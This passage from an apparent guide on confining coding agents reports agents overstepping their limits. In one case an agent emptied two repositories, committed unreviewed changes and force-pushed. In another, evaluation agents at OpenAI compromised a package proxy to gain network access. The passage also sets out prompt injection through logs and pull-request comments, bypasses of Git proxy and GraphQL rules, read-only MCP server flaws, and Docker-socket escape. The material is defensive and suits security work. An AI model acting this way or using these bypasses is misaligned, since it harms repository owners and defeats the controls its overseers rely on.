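Programs often write more into their logs than their developers intended, such as a web address containing a login token. A path allowlist can exclude a directory but can't allow only the harmless lines in a permitted file. The best protection is to keep secrets out of the logs.

Settings files are even more likely to contain secrets. One of Datadog's example requests for the feature is to show the contents of `datadog.yaml`, the Datadog Agent's main settings file, which usually contains the API key the Agent uses to send data to the customer's account. The guide's example of narrower settings also permits `cat`, which prints files, in the directory that holds `datadog.yaml`. An owner who copies the example may expose the key, unless the key is stored elsewhere or the runner's account can't read the file. It is safer to permit only the log directories an investigation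 needs.

Command output goes to Datadog's backend and then to the agent's program, so Datadog can't be literally right when it promises on its sign-up page to diagnose problems without "sending any data from the host". If another company runs the model, that company also receives the output.

Some commands also read information that the path allowlist doesn't cover. According to the README, `ss` can always list the server's network connections, `ip route` its routing table and `df` the capacity of its disks. `ps` gets its list of processes in a similar way. The agent can't choose which files these commands read, because the locations are fixed in the code or set by the program that embeds rshell. But a list of connections may still reveal which database the shop uses, and an owner who wants to hide this has to leave `ss` off the command allowlist. By contrast, `lsof` lists open files but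 replaces paths outside the permitted directories with "(restricted)".

rshell's `ping` command sends packets to a computer that the agent chooses, although Datadog also claims that rshell has "no network egress", meaning that nothing leaves over the network. Datadog prevents the worst abuse by blocking `ping`'s flood mode and limiting how many packets it sends and how often. But looking up a computer's name reveals that name to other servers, so even a short name could carry data out. Most log investigations don't need `ping`, and the owner can leave it out.

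Logs can also carry prompt injections to the agent. Web servers often log the addresses that visitors request, so an attacker can put text into the log by requesting an address that contains it. Datadog warns customers that its MCP server returns such text as data but "can't control how your agent interprets it".

A manipulated agent can't change anything through rshell, but it may have other tools. Datadog's MCP server offers tools that delete notebooks or archive up to 500 security alerts in one call. If the user's permissions cover those tools, text in a log could lead the agent to archive the alerts that an attack caused. Datadog recommends granting only the permissions and groups of tools that a task needs. A developer who only needs the agent to read logs could enable just the remote-actions group.

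### Testing a new implementation

Datadog's `sort` is much newer than the ordinary one, which people have used and examined for decades. The rshell repository dates from March 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data about open-source projects. A mistake in one of the new commands could be serious because the commands run inside the runner's process. If a developer forgot a path check, an agent might read any file that the runner's account can read. A command that used too much memory could stop the runner.

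To read files, rshell uses `os.Root`, a Go feature that restricts access to a chosen directory and everything below it. A symbolic link inside a permitted directory can point to a file elsewhere. According to the README, rshell follows such links for reading, but nobody can open a file outside the allowlist. The target therefore presumably has to be in another permitted directory. An owner could check this with a harmless test file before relying on it.

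By April 2026, rshell's repository had more than 900 test scenarios, according to Datadog's README for version 0.0.13. The tests run the scenarios in both rshell and bash and compare the results, according to another copy of the README. This is a good way to find wrong output, but it can't show whether a restriction works, because bash has no such restriction. Datadog therefore needs separate tests for security.

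Some of those tests come from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs. Tessl's *gtfobins-validate* page reproduces the instructions in rshell's repository for the coding agent that writes these tests. For every command, the agent looks up the known techniques and decides whether rshell's design, the path allowlist or a missing option should stop each one. It then writes a test that tries the technique, unless the design makes it impossible. According to the instructions, the main remaining danger is reading forbidden files. The catalogue contains only published techniques, so it won't include errors that exist only in Datadog's new code.

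The repository also includes a program that checks the source code and limits which functions from other Go packages each file may use. This check could stop a developer from accidentally writing code that opens a file without going through the path allowlist.

The documentation also shows that Datadog is still revising its view of the risks. In mid-May 2026, the README for version 0.0.18 still stated that the system directory that `ps` reads "does not expose host data". A week later, the README for version 0.0.20 explained that `ps` skips process arguments to avoid leaking secrets. The earlier statement was too broad, though the change doesn't prove that earlier versions leaked anything.

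There appear to be no public security advisories for rshell. That is only weak evidence of safety, because the project is young and its repository had no security policy file in April to tell outsiders how to report a flaw.

Whether rshell can write files depends on how a developer configures it. According to the guide, rshell has no commands that write to the file system. But the June README describes a remediation mode, which adds commands for truncating files and logs and allows writes to directories that the configuration marks as writable. Read-only mode is the default, and the remote-actions feature offers only read-only commands. Another product that uses the same library could turn on remediation mode, so products that include rshell aren't necessarily read-only.

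### The cost of missing features

Language models have learned to write bash, but rshell supports only part of its syntax. Datadog's *Shell Features Reference* lists `while` loops, `case` statements, functions and arithmetic among the features rshell blocks. A script that uses one of them fails before any of it runs, and the agent has to rewrite it. To help, rshell has a `help` command that lists the supported features and the permitted commands and directories.

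Missing programs are harder to work around. An agent investigating the shop can't query its database or use its container system's client, because Datadog hasn't rewritten those programs. The agent also can't restart a failed service. fawdyinc's *ShellGuard*, another tool for diagnosing servers, instead gives agents restricted access to real bash over SSH, so it can support database queries without a rewritten client. However, it has to filter commands for programs that can do more than read.

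Datadog keeps adding commands to close these gaps. `awk` was missing from version 0.0.22 in June but included by version 0.0.26 in September. Since `awk` is a programming language, it needs many limits of its own. The documentation for *awk* (2026) lists maximum sizes of 256 KiB for a program, 1 MiB for a single record and 10 MiB for the output. Each new command makes rshell more useful but also adds code that could contain a security flaw.

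### Control by the vendor

Datadog's backend controls the command allowlist, so Datadog can also give agents new abilities without the server's owner doing anything. Gas Town's proxy had a similar weakness, because upgrading its main program could add subcommands to the allowlist.

The owner's lists protect against this. Datadog describes them as a way to restrict access further, so a command the backend adds later should stay unavailable if the owner's list omits it. An owner who sets no list accepts whatever Datadog permits. It makes sense to set both the command list and the path list, even if they match Datadog's current choices, and to change them only after a review.

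Even with local lists, customers have to trust Datadog, because it writes the code that enforces the lists and every request passes through its backend. An attacker who controlled the backend could send commands to all the servers that use the runner. An attacker with access to a customer's Datadog account could do the same on that customer's servers, if the account had the necessary permissions. In both cases rshell would limit the attacker to reading, and a narrow path list would limit what the attacker could read.

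## Git pushes and GitHub requests through a proxy

The coding agent used by Karakun's programmer emptied two repositories while trying to undo its own mistake. According to the programmer's August 2026 account, one of the deletion commits also started a production deployment at Vercel, which hosts websites and rebuilds them when their code changes. The build failed, so Vercel kept the previous version online. If the build had succeeded, it could have replaced the live site.

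When the agent reported the accident, it hadn't checked what else its pushes had set off. It had also prepared the reversal with an option that allows inspection before committing, but committed without looking. Two weeks later, in another repository, Git rejected one of its pushes because the agent's information about the server's branch was out of date. The agent immediately forced the push through, which did no damage because it replaced only the agent's own earlier commit.

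Git hooks can stop such pushes, but a process in the agent's environment can skip them. A proxy on the host can check every push that passes through it, whichever program started the push. The proxy doesn't need to see the agent's command, because the push contains the names of the branches it would change.

### What a push contains

A Git commit records one version of a project's files, and Git identifies each commit by a long number. A ref is a name that points to a commit, usually a branch or a tag. When a developer pushes to a branch, the Git client sends new commits to a server and asks it to point the branch at the latest one. According to Git's manual page on its HTTP protocol, this takes two requests:

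1. The client sends a GET request for `info/refs` and names the service it wants, `git-receive-pack`. The server returns a list of its refs and the commit each one points to.
2. The client sends a POST request to `git-receive-pack`. This begins with one line for each ref the client wants to change, giving the old commit, the new commit and the name of the ref. After the list come the packed objects, which are the commits and file contents that the server still lacks.

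In simplified form and with shortened commit numbers, a push to a branch for the bug in issue 12 looks like this:

```
POST /example/project.git/git-receive-pack

441b40d 0a53e9d refs/heads/fix-issue-12
0000
PACK ...
```

The line `0000` ends the list. A number made up entirely of zeros means "no commit", so the same three fields can describe every kind of change:

| Old commit | New commit | Effect on the ref |
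|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A commit | Creates it |
| A commit | Another commit | Updates it |
| A commit | Zeros | Deletes it |

The server unpacks the objects and checks that each ref still points to the old commit. According to Git's *pack-protocol*, it also runs any update hooks the administrator has installed, which the agent can't skip because they are on the server. The server changes the refs only after these steps.

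The list of refs comes before the packed objects, so a proxy can refuse a push after reading a few lines. The check could look like this, where `changes` holds the parsed list and `branch` is the branch that the developer assigned to the sandbox:

```python
def check_push(changes, branch):
    if len(changes) != 1:
        raise Refused("push one branch at a time")
    old, new, ref = changes[0]
    if ref != "refs/heads/" + branch:
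        raise Refused("this session can only push to " + branch)
    if set(new) == {"0"}:
        raise Refused("this session cannot delete its branch")
```

If the push passes, the proxy replaces the sandbox's proxy credential with the real GitHub token and forwards the request. GitHub then applies its own rules.

The first test in the function matters because one push can change many refs, and a proxy that read only the first line would miss the others. A client with an incomplete copy of the history can also put extra lines before the list of ref changes, and a signed push replaces that list with a certificate that contains the changes. The safest approach is to refuse any format the proxy can't fully parse.

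The list shows where a push goes but not what it contains. A forced push, which can discard commits from a branch, has the same form as an ordinary update. To recognise one, the proxy has to check whether the new commit builds on the old one, which may require the packed objects and a copy of the repository. The list doesn't show deleted files either, so each of the deletions at Karakun would have looked like one normal update to main. The push may also be small, because it doesn't contain the files it removes. Deleting 723 files can take less data than correcting a spelling mistake. A rule against pushing to main would have stopped both deletions, since it doesn't depend on the contents of the push.

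A proxy can read the list only if the encrypted connection ends at the proxy. The developer can configure Git in the sandbox to use the proxy's address instead of GitHub's, or the proxy can intercept connections to GitHub with a certificate that the sandbox trusts. Git can also push over SSH by starting `git-receive-pack` on the server directly, so the developer has to block that route or check it in the same way.

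### Anthropic's branch rule

Claude Code on the web, which Anthropic released in October 2025, runs its coding agent in a cloud sandbox and sends all Git traffic through a proxy outside it. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the Git client in the sandbox logs in to this proxy with a credential of limited scope. The proxy verifies the credential, checks the contents of the request, and attaches the real token before sending the request to GitHub. For example, it checks that the agent pushes only to the configured branch.

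In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still listed a rule of this kind, which allowed pushes only to the session's current working branch. According to the current documentation, the proxy blocks branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, such as a tag, but it "doesn't limit which branches a push can update". Users who want such a limit have to set up branch protection or rulesets on GitHub, which GitHub itself applies to pushes.

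In an accident like Karakun's, the 2025 rule would have blocked the pushes to main. The current proxy would forward all of them, including the ones that emptied the repositories, because removing every file from a branch doesn't delete the branch. Users who had relied on the older rule lost this protection without changing any settings. Datadog's customers also depend on their vendor, which controls the command list for rshell, but they can narrow that list locally. Anthropic's users can add the missing rule only on GitHub.

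The proxy also limits requests to GitHub's API, the interface that programs use, to repositories that the user has attached to the session. If the user supplies no GitHub token, programs in the virtual machine get the placeholder text "proxy-injected" instead of a token, and the proxy replaces it with the real credential in outgoing requests. If the user sets a token in the environment's settings, it enters the virtual machine unchanged, and any command there can read it. On self-hosted machines, the organisation supplies the Git credentials, but it can choose to use Anthropic's proxy.

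Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web* warns that blocking `git push` in the agent's settings may not stop all pushes, because the sessions also come with built-in GitHub tools. Those tools send their requests through the proxy, so a rule there could cover them too. However, the proxy would need separate checks for Git's protocol and for GitHub's API, which can write a file to a branch without a Git push.

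### Recording pushes and refusing them all

Eugene Petrenko's *What Did the Agent Just Push?* (June 2026) describes a similar proxy. Petrenko runs many agents on the same code and wants to know which commits each agent produced and whether it changed only the branches he allowed. The agent's own summary isn't reliable evidence for either.

Like Anthropic's proxy, his proxy keeps the real key out of the sandbox. The agent gets a short-lived token that works only at the proxy, so even if it disables every control in its sandbox, it still has only that token. Gas Town's host proxy also accepts Git pushes from its containers, but stores them in a repository on the host.

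Petrenko also wants the proxy to capture every commit and record which agent made it. This helps with damage that a branch rule can't prevent. For example, if an agent force-pushes over its own branch, someone can recover the earlier commits from the proxy's copy. He uses Git hooks inside the sandbox only for extra records and as a fallback for developers who control the sandbox image but not its network.

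Some agents don't need to push. *rogitproxy* (2026), from the networking software company Tailscale, lets sandboxed virtual machines read private repositories but not change them. The proxy permits only `git-upload-pack`, the service a Git server uses to send data to clients. It refuses all other requests, including those for `git-receive-pack`, which handles pushes.

This is much simpler than checking branches, because the proxy doesn't have to parse a list of changes. It can log in to GitHub with a token for a GitHub App, an identity that GitHub provides for programs, so the agent needs no GitHub credential. An administrator lists which users or machines may read which repositories, and Tailscale's network identifies the caller. Tailscale describes these per-repository permissions only for GitHub App logins, so they may not apply to other forms of login.

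A read-only proxy suits an agent that answers questions about code or looks for the cause of a bug. If the agent writes a fix, someone has to copy the files out of the sandbox and push them, which is slower but gives that person a chance to read them. If the sandbox can also reach the open internet, the proxy doesn't stop a prompt-injected agent from downloading private code and sending it elsewhere.

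### GitHub's API in OpenShell

GitHub's API uses ordinary web requests. The main part, the REST API, gives each repository, issue and file its own address, and the HTTP method indicates what to do with it. GET reads, POST usually creates, PUT replaces and DELETE removes. A proxy can therefore roughly distinguish reads from writes without understanding GitHub's individual operations.

NVIDIA's OpenShell, a program that runs agents in sandboxes, uses this distinction in its default policy. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a developer asks Claude Code to write a small script and push it to a repository. The agent tries to add the file through the API with a PUT request. OpenShell's proxy blocks the request before it reaches GitHub and logs the method, the address and the rule that applied. If the agent reads the log, it can tell that the policy blocked the push and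 that a different token wouldn't help.

The tutorial then has the developer copy the agent's explanation into another coding agent, which runs on the developer's machine and writes a new policy. This passes text from a sandboxed agent to one with more access. If a prompt injection has influenced the first agent, its explanation could contain instructions for the second. It would be safer for the developer to take the reason from OpenShell's log, which is visible outside the sandbox. NVIDIA does tell developers to review the generated policy before they apply it.

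NVIDIA's example of the finished policy permits these requests to Git's own addresses on GitHub:

```yaml
- allow: { method: GET,  path: "/<org>/<repo>.git/info/refs*" }
- allow: { method: POST, path: "/<org>/<repo>.git/git-upload-pack" }
- allow: { method: POST, path: "/<org>/<repo>.git/git-receive-pack" }
```

The last line permits pushes to one repository, and only the program `/usr/bin/git` may use these rules. But the rule matches only the address and the method. Branch names are in the body of the POST request, so the agent can push to main or delete any branch that GitHub lets the token delete. An agent with this policy could repeat the Karakun accident.

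For the API, the policy permits every method on addresses under the chosen repository. The agent only needed to add one file, but it can now also close issues and merge pull requests, because the token NVIDIA requires has the broad "repo" scope, which covers these operations. OpenShell puts the token in an environment variable inside the sandbox. The tutorial also tells the developer to paste the token into the conversation with Claude Code when the agent asks, which makes it part of the model's input.

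The policy may leave a larger gap in the part that lets Python install packages. That part allows Python to connect to github.com and api.github.com without specifying methods or paths. If OpenShell doesn't inspect these connections, a Python program could use the token without following the GitHub rules. NVIDIA writes that this part is the same in the default policy. Developers who use the policy can check for this gap by testing whether a harmless write to GitHub from Python fails.

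### GET-only rules and added credentials

Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers for websites and programs, also offers sandboxes for agents. Its *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes outbound Workers, small programs outside the sandbox that handle its web requests. Cloudflare added them in April 2026, and developers can use them to write such rules as ordinary code. In the simplest example, the Worker forwards GET requests. It logs any request with another method and returns status 405, which means the server doesn't allow that method.

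In another example, the handler adds a secret key to every request to a private code host, so the sandbox never holds the key. The handler can choose a different key for each sandbox. It doesn't check the request method, so a developer who also wants to prevent writes has to add that check.

Anthropic's cloud environments offer something similar for services other than GitHub. Users can store a "network secret", which a proxy adds to requests to the hosts they choose. Anthropic notes that sessions can usually reach those hosts even if the environment's network rules would otherwise block them. Adding a secret can therefore give the agent access to a blocked host as well as the use of a key.

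Cloudflare argues that custom code is useful when a service's permissions are too coarse, because the developer can write finer ones. The rules can also change during a task. A sandbox might start with access to GitHub and a package registry, download what the project needs, and then lose both connections before the agent reads any text from strangers.

### Why the HTTP method is an imperfect guide

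A GET-only rule blocks some reads and lets some harmful requests through:

| Request | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read issue 12 through REST | GET | Reads |
| Comment on issue 12 through REST | POST | Writes |
| Download commits with Git | GET, then POST | Reads |
| Push commits with Git | GET, then POST | Writes |
| Read issue 12 through GraphQL | POST | Reads |
| Comment on issue 12 through GraphQL | POST | Writes |
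| Open a web address that contains a stolen password | GET | Sends data out |

Git uses POST for downloads because the client has to send the server lists of the commits it needs and already has. Cloudflare's GET-only handler would therefore stop an agent from fetching code from GitHub with Git. A proxy can distinguish downloads from pushes by the URL, which ends in `git-upload-pack` for a download and `git-receive-pack` for a push.

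GraphQL, a language for describing the data or change a program wants, is harder to filter. GitHub accepts all GraphQL requests at a single address, and both reads and writes arrive as POST requests. They differ only in the body, where a read is a query and a write is a mutation.

Anthropic's proxy blocks all GraphQL requests, even if the user supplies a token. Some ordinary commands in GitHub's command-line client, including `gh issue` and `gh pr`, fail because they use GraphQL. The agent has to use the REST API instead, and it can't use the few GitHub features that exist only in GraphQL.

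OpenShell reads the request body instead. NVIDIA's policy permits all GraphQL queries and three mutations, which create an issue, update an issue and add a comment. It denies three others, including those that delete a branch or change its protection. However, the policy also permits every REST method for the repository, and GitHub's REST interface has equivalents for both operations, so the denials have little effect unless the developer also narrows the REST rule.

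NVIDIA writes that the policy denies API access to repositories it doesn't list. The REST addresses contain the repository's name, but the GraphQL address doesn't, and the GraphQL rules don't specify a repository. So the agent may be able to read or comment in any repository the token covers. A proxy could prevent this by looking up which repository each request refers to, or by using a token that covers only one repository. Refusing GraphQL, as Anthropic does, is simpler.

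GET requests can also leak data through the web address. The risk is small on GitHub, where an attacker can't normally read the server's logs, but serious with Cloudflare's first example, which forwards GET requests to any host on the internet. A GET-only rule therefore needs a list of permitted hosts too. Some badly designed services make changes in response to GET requests, so a developer should check for this before treating every GET request as a read.

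### A separate account, a narrow token and branch protection

A developer could instead have GitHub enforce the limits. The agent would get its own account or GitHub App and a token for one repository, and a rule on GitHub would prevent it from changing main.

Karakun's programmer considers branch protection the most effective safeguard and probably one of the easiest to set up. It works on every machine and for pushes from any program. GitHub also applies it to changes made through the API, so the developer doesn't need the separate check for each route that a proxy requires. The programmer had left the two branches unprotected because they belonged to personal projects and nobody else pushed to them. If the agent had needed to open a pull request, the automatic tests would have caught both the broken settings and the deletions.

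When the agent pushes with the user's credentials, GitHub treats the pushes as the user's. A branch protection rule that blocks the agent therefore also blocks the user's direct pushes, and an exception for the user also applies to the agent. Giving the agent a separate account that can't bypass the rules solves this, and also keeps the agent's mistakes from appearing under the user's name.

In Claude Code on the web, the proxy may attach the user's own GitHub token. Anthropic now relies on GitHub's rules to limit which branches the agent can push to, so a repository owner who can bypass those rules may get no protection from them. Before relying on branch protection, the owner should check which identity the session uses and whether that identity can bypass the rules.

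Combining these measures with the proxy takes more setup work, but each part covers a likely failure of another. The narrow token is safest in the proxy, where the agent can't copy it, and GitHub's rules would still protect main if the proxy misread a list of refs.

### Limiting one agent to one branch

Petrenko writes that his limits on pushes are potentially "hard-to-impossible to implement out of the box" with GitHub or another outside host. Onur Solmaz (2026) made a similar complaint in January, writing that GitHub can't easily restrict an agent in a particular sandbox to one branch, and that an out-of-control agent could delete everyone's branches and close their pull requests. He also wanted a bot that can't approve code, so that an employee couldn't trick it into bypassing a review.

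Whether they are right depends on the limit:

| Limit | With GitHub's own features | With a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't change main | Branch protection and an account without exceptions | Refuse pushes to main and API requests that change it |
| The agent can use only one repository | A token for that repository | Check the repository in each request |
| Each sandbox can push to only one branch | A separate identity and rule for each sandbox | Compare the ref with the sandbox's assigned branch |
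| The agent can open pull requests but not close or approve them | Difficult, because the same permission covers several operations | Accept only the request that opens one |

The first two limits are routine on GitHub. The third is possible, but impractical for someone who starts dozens of short-lived sandboxes a day. GitHub attaches permissions to accounts and apps, so it can't distinguish two sandboxes that use the same identity. An administrator can partly enforce the third limit by reserving branch names that begin with `agent/` for agents and blocking agents from all other branches. That protects people's work from the agents, but one agent can still overwrite another's branch.

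Another option is to give each agent its own copy of the repository, called a fork, and a token that can write only to that copy. The agent then can't change any branch in the original, and a person can bring its changes over through a pull request. An organisation would also have to automate creating and deleting each agent's fork and token.

Petrenko and Solmaz are therefore right about limits for individual sandboxes, but their complaints don't apply to basic protection of main. A proxy can enforce per-sandbox limits without a change of Git host. Anthropic's first proxy restricted each session to its configured branch while the code stayed on GitHub. However, someone has to build and maintain such a proxy, and Anthropic's later change shows that a vendor may not keep the rule.

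### What a permitted push can still do

Even if the proxy lets an agent push only to `fix-issue-12` and GitHub protects `main`, a prompt-injected agent can still push any code to its branch, and other systems may run that code.

Many projects automatically build and test every push on a separate server. Even if the agent's sandbox has no internet access, this server often does, and it may hold keys for publishing packages or deploying a website. A proxy that checks only the branch's name would let the agent push a harmful test or build script to an allowed branch, and the script could use those keys when the server runs it.

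The developer can reduce this risk by withholding secrets from builds of the agent's branches and requiring approval before those builds start. GitHub can also refuse changes to the files that define its automatic builds if the token lacks a special permission. This helps only partly, because those files usually run scripts and tests elsewhere in the repository, which the agent must be able to edit. For critical systems, Karakun's programmer recommends keeping tests away from real services and requiring a separate approval for each deployment.

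Pull requests add a human check only if someone reads the change. Anthropic says that in the usual workflow for Claude Code on the web, the agent pushes to a new branch, and the user then reviews the changes and creates the pull request. An attacker's code may look like a normal fix, and the agent can write a reassuring description for it. Karakun's programmer notes that even a pull request that merges automatically once the tests pass would have prevented the accident. That arrangement works against obvious mistakes, but an attacker can write harmful code that passes the tests, and nobody has to look at it before it merges.

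Code may also change after a reviewer approves it. Claude Code's auto-fix feature watches a pull request and, according to Anthropic, pushes a change when a test fails or a reviewer leaves a comment, if the solution seems clear. This saves time, but it means a comment can lead to new code on the branch. If strangers can comment, they can attempt a prompt injection. The repository's owner can require a new approval after every push, so that an earlier approval doesn't cover later code.

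A push can also publish private data. If the repository is public, anyone can read what the agent pushes, which could include any password or customer file that the agent can read in its sandbox. A proxy could search the packed objects for known secrets, but it would miss an encoded one. Deleting the file in a later commit leaves it in the branch's history, and deleting the branch doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. The owner therefore has to replace any password or key that was pushed.

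## Permitted operations and wrappers that proved unsafe

A permitted push can do harm even if the proxy applies its rule correctly. A wrapper can also have a flaw that allows operations its developer meant to block. Security researchers found such flaws in two servers that Anthropic published as reference examples, one for Git and one for PostgreSQL.

Both servers are wrappers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP servers often run outside the sandbox that confines an agent's shell commands. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, covers only shell commands and the processes they start, according to Anthropic. An MCP server on a developer's computer can therefore open any file the developer can, unless someone confines the server separately.

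### A read-only database server that could write

The PostgreSQL server let an agent list tables and run SQL queries. Its access was supposed to be read-only, so that an agent could, for example, answer questions about a shop's orders without being able to change them. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how this restriction failed.

Before each query, the server opened a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as a unit, and PostgreSQL blocks every write in a read-only transaction until it ends. The server then ran the agent's query, returned the result and ended the transaction.

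This design relied on the agent's text containing only one statement. But the server's database library accepted several statements in the same text, and one of them could end the transaction early. PostgreSQL then ran the remaining statements with all the permissions of the server's database account. An attacker didn't need access to the server, because a prompt injection could lead the agent to send such a text.

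The repaired server sends the agent's text as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single statement. It also closes the database connection after every call. Previously, it kept connections open for reuse, so a setting that one caller changed could affect the next. Datadog Security Labs showed that an attacker could use this to make other users' queries fail.

The researchers classify the flaw as SQL injection. The usual remedy is to write the query in advance and let the caller supply only values, such as a customer number. That would turn the server into a set of purpose-built functions like those in the SSH dispatcher. It would be safer, but the agent could answer only the questions a developer had foreseen.

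### A wrapper's check and a database account

A developer can also give the server a database account that has no permission to write. PostgreSQL checks an account's permissions for every statement, so the rule doesn't depend on how the wrapper handles the text. The table shows what each measure stops:

| Attempt | Original server, account that can write | Repaired server, account that can write | Original server, account that can only read |
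|---|---|---|---|
| Send one statement that writes | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| End the transaction, then write | Succeeds | Refused | Refused |
| Change a setting that affects later calls | Succeeds | No effect on later calls | Succeeds |
| Read private data in a permitted table | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A read-only account is the better way to prevent writes. It would have protected the data before anyone knew about the flaw, and it covers other programs that log in with the same account. The repair is still necessary because a read-only account can change settings on a shared connection. The case in the last row needs narrower permissions. PostgreSQL can limit an account to certain tables or columns, which helps if the agent needs order totals but not customer names.

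A read-only PostgreSQL account may still be able to change data, because developers can write functions that run with their owner's permissions and the account may be able to call one that writes. This is another example of the confused deputy problem.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has had similar trouble with its own MCP server for PostgreSQL. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a bulletin of 4 September, reports that the server's denylist of SQL inputs was incomplete, so an attacker might bypass its read-only mode and change data. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reported a second way to bypass read-only mode, which could let an attacker run operating system commands on the database's machine. Both flaws affect versions before 1.1.7.

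The second flaw, a mistake in the wrapper, could have let someone run commands only on PostgreSQL servers that customers manage themselves, and only if the MCP server's account was a superuser or had a special permission to start programs.

In both bulletins, AWS calls a dedicated account with minimal privileges "the strongest control". For read-only use, it recommends granting the account only the rights to connect, use the necessary schemas (groups of tables) and read from them. It also recommends making the account's transactions read-only by default. A PostgreSQL session can normally change that default, so withholding write permissions matters more. AWS also advises keeping the denylist as a second barrier.

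### A Git server that ignored its repository setting

The reference Git server, mcp-server-git, offers operations such as showing a repository's history and committing changes. According to its documentation, starting the server with the path of one repository restricts it to that repository. Cyata, a security company that sells controls for AI agents, explains in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* that the restriction had no effect.

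Every call to the server included a repository path, which the server opened without comparing it with the configured one. A prompt-injected agent could therefore use the server on any repository that the server's account could open. This flaw is CVE-2025-68145.

Version 2025.12.18 added the missing comparison. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package*, the server now works out where both paths lead before comparing them. Comparing only the text would miss a path that begins with the permitted folder and then leaves it through a symbolic link or a step up to the parent folder.

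A second flaw, CVE-2025-68144, is an argument injection. The server's `git_diff` tool shows the differences between versions of a project, and the caller names the version to compare with. The server passed that name to Git without checking that it was a branch or a commit. A caller could instead supply a Git option that writes the result to a file, and so use a tool for viewing changes to overwrite files outside the repository. The `git_checkout` tool had the same flaw.

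GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) describes the fix, which is also in version 2025.12.18. The server rejects values that begin with a dash, then uses Git to check that the value refers to an existing version. The second check is an allowlist because it accepts only names already in the repository. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, lists 13 affected releases, beginning with 0.2.0.

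VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* reports the same mistake in three tools of a Git server written by other developers, up to version 2.15.3.

Anthropic's server had two more flaws of this kind. Its `git_init` tool could create a repository in any folder the server could reach. The maintainers removed the tool because the server only has to work with existing repositories. The `git_add` tool accepted files from outside the repository until version 2026.1.14. It had used a library function that didn't check where files were, so, as GitLab explains, the maintainers switched to Git's own command, which rejects files from outside the repository. A developer who replaces a tool's command with a library function should check that the function applies the same limits.

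Cyata found that the flaws were most serious when the agent could also write files, either through a second MCP server or through the code editor. An attacker could then use the flaws together with Git settings that the agent had written to run code outside the sandbox. Reviewing each server on its own could miss this, so Cyata recommends checking which servers run together.

Datadog Security Labs and Cyata describe their own tests and report no attacks on real users. Two reference servers are too few to show how common such flaws are in wrappers generally. But both were short programs with clearly stated limits, and a developer could have found the mistake in either one by reading a few lines of code.

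### The wrapper as a target

Because the agent can contact the wrapper, an attacker may try to take over the wrapper. An attacker who succeeds can bypass the allowlist and use the wrapper's credential, files and network connections directly. In July 2026, agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI compromised a package proxy (a server that downloads software packages for other machines) that they had permission to use, and gained its network access (OpenAI, 2026).

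GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that developers, who usually judge each entry on a network allowlist by what data could leave through it, should also ask what the service at that address can reach. A workload that takes over the service gains the same access. GitLab recommends treating an internal service as if it were on the public internet whenever untrusted code can contact it.

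GitLab's other advice, written for package proxies, also applies to the GitHub wrapper that lists issues and posts comments. The sandbox should be able to send only those two requests, and shouldn't be able to reach any settings page or address for issuing new tokens that the wrapper has. The wrapper needs to contact only GitHub, so a firewall can block its connections to everything else, including other machines on the developer's network.

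Running the wrapper under its own account, with a token for one repository, also limits what an attacker gains by taking it over. For MCP servers, Anthropic suggests starting the server in its own sandbox, using the same program that confines Claude Code's shell commands. A Git server confined to one folder could not have opened other repositories, even with the flaw in its path check.

A small wrapper is easier to monitor than a large one because its normal traffic is regular. GitLab suggests alerts for a package proxy when connections stay open, large amounts of data leave, or a client requests many packages that don't exist. For the GitHub wrapper, twenty refused requests in a minute would be a good reason to investigate, since they may come from a confused agent or from someone testing the limits.

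An attacker who takes over the wrapper may be able to change even a log on the host if the wrapper's account can write to it, so it is better to send a copy of the log to another machine immediately.

### The Docker socket

An attacker can bypass the wrapper if the sandbox offers another way to reach the host. Coding agents often need Docker, a program that runs software in containers, to start a test database or build an image. Docker does its work in a background service on the host, which other programs control through a Unix socket. The easiest way to give the agent Docker is to make that socket available in the sandbox.

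*ai-jail*, a sandbox program for coding agents, has an option, off by default, that lets the agent send requests to Docker's service on the host. Its documentation on Docs.rs warns that this gives the agent "effective host root", the powers of the host's administrator. Docker's service normally runs as the administrator and can give a new container access to any folder on the host. The agent can therefore request a container that gets around ai-jail's other protections, such as an empty home folder and a list of forbidden paths.

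With this access, an agent could read the GitHub wrapper's token or change its allowlist. The wrapper might still block the deletion of a comment, but the agent could delete it with the stolen token.

claw-wrap also uses a Unix socket, but it checks each request against the owner's rules, while Docker's service assumes that anyone who can use its socket is allowed to control it. A developer therefore has to know what is behind each socket in the sandbox. GitLab's agents have a setting that opens all of them at once, and GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* advises turning it on only when necessary and in trusted environments.

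ai-jail has a second option of this kind, which lets the agent ask the host's service manager to start programs outside the sandbox. It is also off by default. However, ai-jail's normal mode on Linux shares a folder that windowed programs need, and that folder can contain other sockets. The normal mode also passes the user's environment variables into the sandbox, including any tokens stored there. ai-jail has a stricter mode for hostile programs.

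Keeping the Docker socket out of the sandbox isn't enough if Docker commands run on the host instead. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic suggests adding it to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Only Claude Code's permission rules and the user's approval limit those commands.

Developers who need containers can run a separate copy of Docker in a virtual machine that holds no credentials. The agent can then control that copy completely without reaching the host. If the agent needs only a test database, a wrapper could offer "start test database" and "stop test database", with the image and all other settings fixed on the host.

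### Sandboxes that fail open

A security measure fails open if work continues without it after it breaks, and fails closed if work stops. A wrapper depends on the sandbox to keep the agent's processes from reading the wrapper's files or contacting the service directly. If the sandbox fails open, those processes may be able to do either.

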